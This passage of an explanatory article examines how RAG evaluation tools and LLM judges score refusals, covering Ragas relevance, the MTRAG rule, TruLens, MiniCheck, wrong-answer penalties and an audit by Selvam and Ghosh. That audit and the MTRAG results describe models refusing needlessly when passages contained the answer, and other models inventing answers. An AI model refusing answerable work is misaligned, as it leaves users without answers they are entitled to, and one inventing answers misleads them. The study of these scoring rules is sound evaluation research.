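High agreement on recognition is still useful, because a judge that overlooks a refusal can't assess it. Suppose a judge recognised 83% of refusals, as Llama 3.1 8B did, and decided correctly whether the context was sufficient 93% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on Joren and colleagues' difficult pairs. If the two kinds of error were independent and the judge rewarded only the refusals it recognised, it would reward about

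0.83 × 0.93 ≈ 77%

of valid refusals. That is only a rough illustration, since the two figures come from different models and different questions. It also assumes that the judge always acts on what it has read, and the results on ContextualJudgeBench give little reason to expect that.

A study of validity would give people and the judge the same question, passages and response, without revealing whether the question is answerable. Both would mark whether the response refuses, whether the passages contain the answer, and whether the response deserves credit. People would also need an "unclear" option, because careful readers can disagree about whether the passages are sufficient. If the judge rejected a valid refusal, its other two answers would show whether it had failed to recognize the refusal, misclassified the passages, or got both right and still favored a substantive answer.

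## How evaluation tools score refusals, and what audits of ordinary answers find

Many teams use ready-made evaluation tools instead of writing their own grading prompts. These tools give separate scores for qualities such as relevance and factual support. Some apply a fixed rule to refusals, and that rule can affect the result more than how well the underlying model reads the passages.

### Relevance scores that ignore the context

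Ragas, a popular set of metrics for RAG systems, includes a score for how relevant a response is to the question. Its documentation page, Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, describes a calculation that works backwards from the response:

1. A language model writes three questions that the response could be answering.
2. An embedding model turns each of them, and the user's real question, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
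3. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question and the three generated ones, usually between 0 and 1.

In the documentation's example, a response giving the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.92.

Ragas has an extra step for refusals, which that page doesn't mention. According to *All for law and law for all* (2025), which describes a RAG system for legal research, the Ragas code classifies each response as committal or noncommittal and multiplies the score of a noncommittal one, such as "I don't know", by zero.

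The context isn't an input at any step, so a refusal scores zero whether or not it is valid. If a system's answers score 0.9 on average and it refuses a share r of the questions, its average relevance is

0.9 × (1 − r)

If 30% of the questions are unanswerable, a system that refuses exactly those questions scores 0.63, while one that invents an answer to each scores 0.90.

The legal researchers had this problem when they compared two prompts. When they recalculated the scores without the zero rule, both prompts scored around 0.9. They concluded that the average mainly reflects how often a system gives noncommittal responses. A low average can therefore be a sign that a system refuses a lot, but it can't show whether the system should have answered.

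Hedged guesses can get unstable scores. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* documents another toolkit's version of the metric, which sets the score to zero only if the model flags the response as noncommittal every time it generates a question. If the model generates three questions and has an independent 80% chance of flagging a hedged guess each time, the guess scores zero on 51% of runs (0.8³) and keeps its full similarity score on the rest.

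The rule makes sense if relevance means only that a response addresses the question. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from another tool's developer, also bases relevance on the question and answer alone and counts a response that "deflects entirely" as a failure. But if a team uses such a score to choose between systems, the system that refuses properly will lose.

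### Rules that depend on whether the question is answerable

Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, score refusals with a rule that does depend on the documents. Their benchmark has 842 tasks, taken from conversations that annotators held with a working RAG system. The annotators labelled each question as answerable, partially answerable or unanswerable from the document collection. A judge then detects whether a response amounts to "I don't know", and the score follows from the two facts together:

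| | Full or partial answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| **Question fully or partly answerable** | Ordinary quality score | 0 |
| **Question unanswerable** | 0 | 1 |

The ordinary quality score comes from one of three metrics. The first combines measures of how closely the response matches a reference answer and the passages. The second is the median score from several judge models. The third is Ragas' faithfulness score, which checks the response against the passages. Katsis and colleagues added the rule because none of these metrics was designed for refusals, whose wording may match nothing in the context.

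Suppose a system responds "I don't know" to the question about compulsory schooling in Massachusetts with both versions of the passage. Ragas generates its three questions, flags the response as noncommittal and returns 0 both times. Under the MTRAG rule, the detector recognises a refusal both times, but the score also depends on the answerability label, so the refusal scores 1 when the question is unanswerable and 0 when it is answerable.

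| Response | Passage | Ragas relevance | MTRAG rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lacks the year | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | Gives the year | 0 | 0 |
| "In 1852" | Lacks the year | about 0.9 | 0 |
| "In 1852" | Gives the year | about 0.9 | Quality score |

The 0.9 is based on the assumption that the answer scores about as well as the one about the Super Bowl. A team that used Ragas relevance to pick the better response would choose "In 1852" for both passages. Over many such questions, the team would choose correctly for 100% of the answerable ones and 0% of the unanswerable ones, for a discrimination score of zero. The MTRAG rule gives the right response for both passages, but only because a person has already decided which questions are answerable.

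Nobody labels the questions that reach a live system as answerable or unanswerable, so TruLens, another evaluation tool, has a model do it. TruLens' *Feedback Template Reference* lists two versions of its groundedness score, which measures how well the retrieved context supports a response. One version also uses two prompts, one to classify whether the question is answerable from the source and one to detect when a statement is an abstention. These prompts supply the two facts that the MTRAG rule needs, so the score can treat the two Massachusetts refusals differently. But if the model misses the date in the passage, the needless refusal will look valid.

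The abstention check applies to statements rather than whole responses, so it should suit a response that answers one part of a question and declines the rest, like the one that gave Granny's name but not her address. TruLens lists both checks only under this function, so a team that chooses the plain groundedness score or the relevance score gets neither.

### What the MTRAG rule rewards

Under the MTRAG rule, a response to an unanswerable question can score zero even if it says that the documents lack the answer. If it also offers some related information, the detector may class it as a partial answer, which scores the same as a complete invention. A full refusal of a partially answerable question also scores zero, although it is right about the missing information.

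The labels also describe the whole document collection, not the passages the model received. This makes no difference when Katsis and colleagues give the model the relevant passages directly. In their most realistic setting, though, the model gets only the top five search results, and their best search method put just 52% of the relevant passages in the top five. If the search misses the evidence and the model refuses for that reason, the refusal still scores zero, so the score measures the performance of the search and model together rather than the model alone.

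Katsis and colleagues also report how often each model correctly chose between answering and refusing. With the relevant passages supplied, seven of their nine models, all from 2024, scored between 86% and 89%. A system that never refuses would score 87%. Of the 842 tasks, 777 have relevant passages and 10 are conversational remarks, which leaves 55 unanswerable questions. All 55 are among the 426 tasks used for this comparison, so always answering would be correct on the other 371.

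Some of the seven models did refuse questions. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B handled unanswerable questions much better than models from other families, and must have lost some points on answerable ones. Llama-3.1-8B did better still on unanswerable questions, but its overall accuracy was only 71% because it refused too often. A single accuracy figure hides these differences, and would do the same for a judge.

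A subtler effect comes from the scale of the quality score. A valid refusal always earns a full point, but even a good answer usually earns less. In a sample with human ratings, GPT-4o's responses to answerable questions averaged 0.46 on the text-matching metric and 0.80 on the judges' metric. Suppose a system believes that a question is answerable with probability p, and that its answer would then earn a quality score of φ. Answering earns p × φ on average and refusing earns 1 − p, so answering pays only if

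p > 1 ÷ (1 + φ)

The system should be at least 68% sure that a question is answerable before it answers if φ is 0.46, but only 56% sure if φ is 0.80. The choice of quality metric therefore changes how cautious the highest-scoring system will be, even though the rule about refusals stays the same.

People's preferences in the same study help little in setting that balance. Annotators compared responses from GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and the human-written references on 159 tasks, of which at most seven were unanswerable. On those, they liked Llama's responses least because it still invented answers. Ragas relevance had almost no correlation with people's overall preferences (−0.03), but Katsis and colleagues attribute this to questions that make sense only with the earlier conversation, so the result is weak evidence for or against the zero rule.

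### Claim checkers and missing evidence

Xu and colleagues ran two of these tools, Ragas and MiniCheck, on ContextualJudgeBench. MiniCheck detects unsupported claims. The percentages are from early 2025, and the discrimination scores and margins are calculated from them.

| Tool | Answerable | Unanswerable | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 62.4 | 60.0 | 22.4 ± 8.5 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 93.6 | 20.4 | 14.0 ± 5.8 |

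Both tools score each response separately, as reward models do, so guessing gives about 50%. Ragas' 60.0% on unanswerable questions is only 10 points better.

Xu and colleagues turned Ragas' separate scores into a choice by applying their order of criteria. The relevance score can't have decided most of the pairs. If Ragas had given nearly every refusal a zero and picked the more relevant response, it would have been right on almost all the answerable questions and almost none of the unanswerable ones. Its balanced results suggest that the faithfulness score decided many of the pairs.

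For MiniCheck, the winner was the response with the higher predicted probability of being supported. The substantive response won on 93.6% of answerable questions and 79.6% of unanswerable ones. The form of a refusal probably explains this. In the New Hampshire lakes example, the correct refusal says that the elevations are missing, but no sentence in the passage says so. A classifier that looks for supporting text may therefore give a low score to a true statement about missing information. An invented answer often repeats names and facts that the passage supports.

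MiniCheck is somewhat sensitive to the context, since it chose the refusal on 20.4% of the pairs where refusing was right and only 6.4% of those where refusing was wrong. Its scores for the answers seem to be informative, but its low scores for the refusals mostly cancel this out. It also picked the more faithful of two substantive answers on 83.2% of question-answering pairs.

That suggests scoring only the substantive response, accepting it if its probability of being supported is above a threshold, and otherwise choosing the refusal. Anyone with the existing probabilities could test this without running the detector again, as long as they set the threshold on separate data. This method would still fail on answers like those in GroUSE that only quote irrelevant passages, because every claim in them is supported. The tool would also need to check that the response addresses the question.

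Some tools report the share of a response's claims that the context supports. A bare "I don't know" contains no claims about the subject, so the share is 0 ÷ 0, and the developer has to choose a value. If the value is 1, even needless refusals are scored as perfectly faithful, and if it is 0, a valid refusal gets the same score as a completely invented answer.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Many benchmarks avoid claim checking and mark each response against an answer key. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a refusal does no better than a wrong answer, and guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of grading penalises models for admitting ignorance. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies their remedy to RAG products by subtracting points for wrong answers:

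score = share correct − 4 × share wrong

A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and a refusal scores zero. A system that is right with probability p therefore gains p − 4(1 − p) points on average from answering, which is positive only if p is above 80%. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for RAG systems, deducts one point for a wrong answer, which lowers the threshold to 50% for an answer that would earn full marks if right.

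The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system answers every question and is right on 70%, while another is right on 60%, wrong on 5% and refuses the other 35%. The first has higher plain accuracy, but with the penalty of four, it scores −0.5 and the second scores 0.4.

This scheme gives every refusal a zero, whether or not it is valid. It still correctly ranks a refusal below a right answer to an answerable question and above a wrong answer to an unanswerable one, which are the usual alternatives, without anyone having to decide whether the context was sufficient. It also ranks a refusal above a wrong answer to an answerable question, which seems more sensible than LegalRewardBench's rule that any attempt at such a question ranks above a refusal.

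The scheme needs an answer key, though, so it can't grade live traffic. It also checks whether an answer is correct, not whether the documents support it. A system that recalled "1852" from its training would earn a full point even if the passage lacked the date. CRAG also puts empty responses, system errors and requests for clarification in the same category as refusals, so its share of "missing" answers can't be read as a refusal rate.

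### Needless refusals in a check for factual errors

Audits of ordinary responses often ask a judge to find only factual errors. In one such audit, Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write responses from passages that each contained a planted error, then had the same three models check the responses against the original passages.

The models had instructions to refuse if the passages were insufficient or contradicted one another. GPT-5.4 refused 5% of the questions, Gemini 18% and Grok 25%. The models saw altered passages while the judges saw the originals, so a refusal that was valid for the altered passages could be needless for the originals.

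The judges flagged refusals that avoided the planted error in 130 of 376 verdicts (34.6%). Up to three judges assessed each refusal, so the share of refusals flagged by at least one judge could range from about a third, if the judges flagged the same refusals, to nearly all, if they flagged different ones.

The study's labels record only whether a response repeated the planted error, so all 130 flags count as false positives. A human reviewer examined 25 such flags on responses of various kinds and found no false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error other than the planted one, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. Only eight of the 25 flags were on refusals, so the false-alarm rate among flagged refusals could still be about 30%.

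In the other 246 verdicts, the judges accepted the refusal. Selvam and Ghosh selected questions that had a validated human answer and at least two original passages labelled as answering them. If those labels are right, all of these refusals were unnecessary given the passages the judges saw.

One published example suggests that the labels sometimes count passages as sufficient when they are not. The question is how the cultural heritage of Letsile Tebogo, an athlete from Botswana, has influenced his career. The refusal states that the passages don't contain sufficient information. GPT-5.4 did not flag Grok's response to this question, explaining that the original passages mention Tebogo and Botswana's sports culture but not how his heritage influenced his career. This explanation addresses whether the passages were sufficient and contradicts the label. Questions about how one thing influenced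 another are prone to this kind of disagreement because a passage can be clearly relevant without explaining the influence.

The reviewer also checked 10 of the unflagged verdicts on refusals and upheld all of them. The original passages may have been insufficient in those cases, or the reviewer, like the judges, may not have counted a needless refusal as a factual error.

The judges' instructions make the second explanation plausible. A judge had to report whether the response contained a factual error, which claim was wrong, and which passage showed it. A refusal such as "the passages don't say" gives the judge little to quote.

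The judges flagged responses that reported a conflict between passages far more often, in 46 of 51 verdicts (90%). One such response said that some passages describe National Dog Month as promoting dog adoption while others say it discourages adoption. That was true of the altered passages but false of the originals. The judges evidently do check statements about the context when those statements are specific enough to contradict, but they are much more likely to accept a vague claim that something is missing.

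The instruction to find factual errors therefore probably explains many of the unflagged refusals, and disagreement about whether the passages are sufficient explains some of the rest. The published totals can't separate the two. A simple follow-up would be to have the same judges rate whether the original passages answer each question. If a judge rates the passages sufficient but didn't flag the refusal, the instruction is the likely cause. If it rates them insufficient, people would need to recheck the passages to see whether the judge or the label is wrong.

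Refusals also matter to the study's main question of whether judges are more lenient toward their own model's responses. Selvam and Ghosh found no clear sign of this among responses that repeated the planted error. Among responses that avoided the error, a judge flagged its own model's responses 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two judges flagged them. The gap disappeared when the researchers excluded refusals, reports of conflict and off-task responses.

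Selvam and Ghosh attribute the gap to their labels being narrower than the judges' task, not to leniency. This explains why a correct flag can be counted as false under the labels, but not why judges with the same task and passages disagree about the same response, since at least one must be wrong. If flags are nearly always right, as the review suggests, the model's own judge is more likely to be wrong for not flagging the response. But the reviewer found no mistakes in the unflagged verdicts either. The quickest way to find out which verdicts are wrong would be to review the refusals the judges disagree on.
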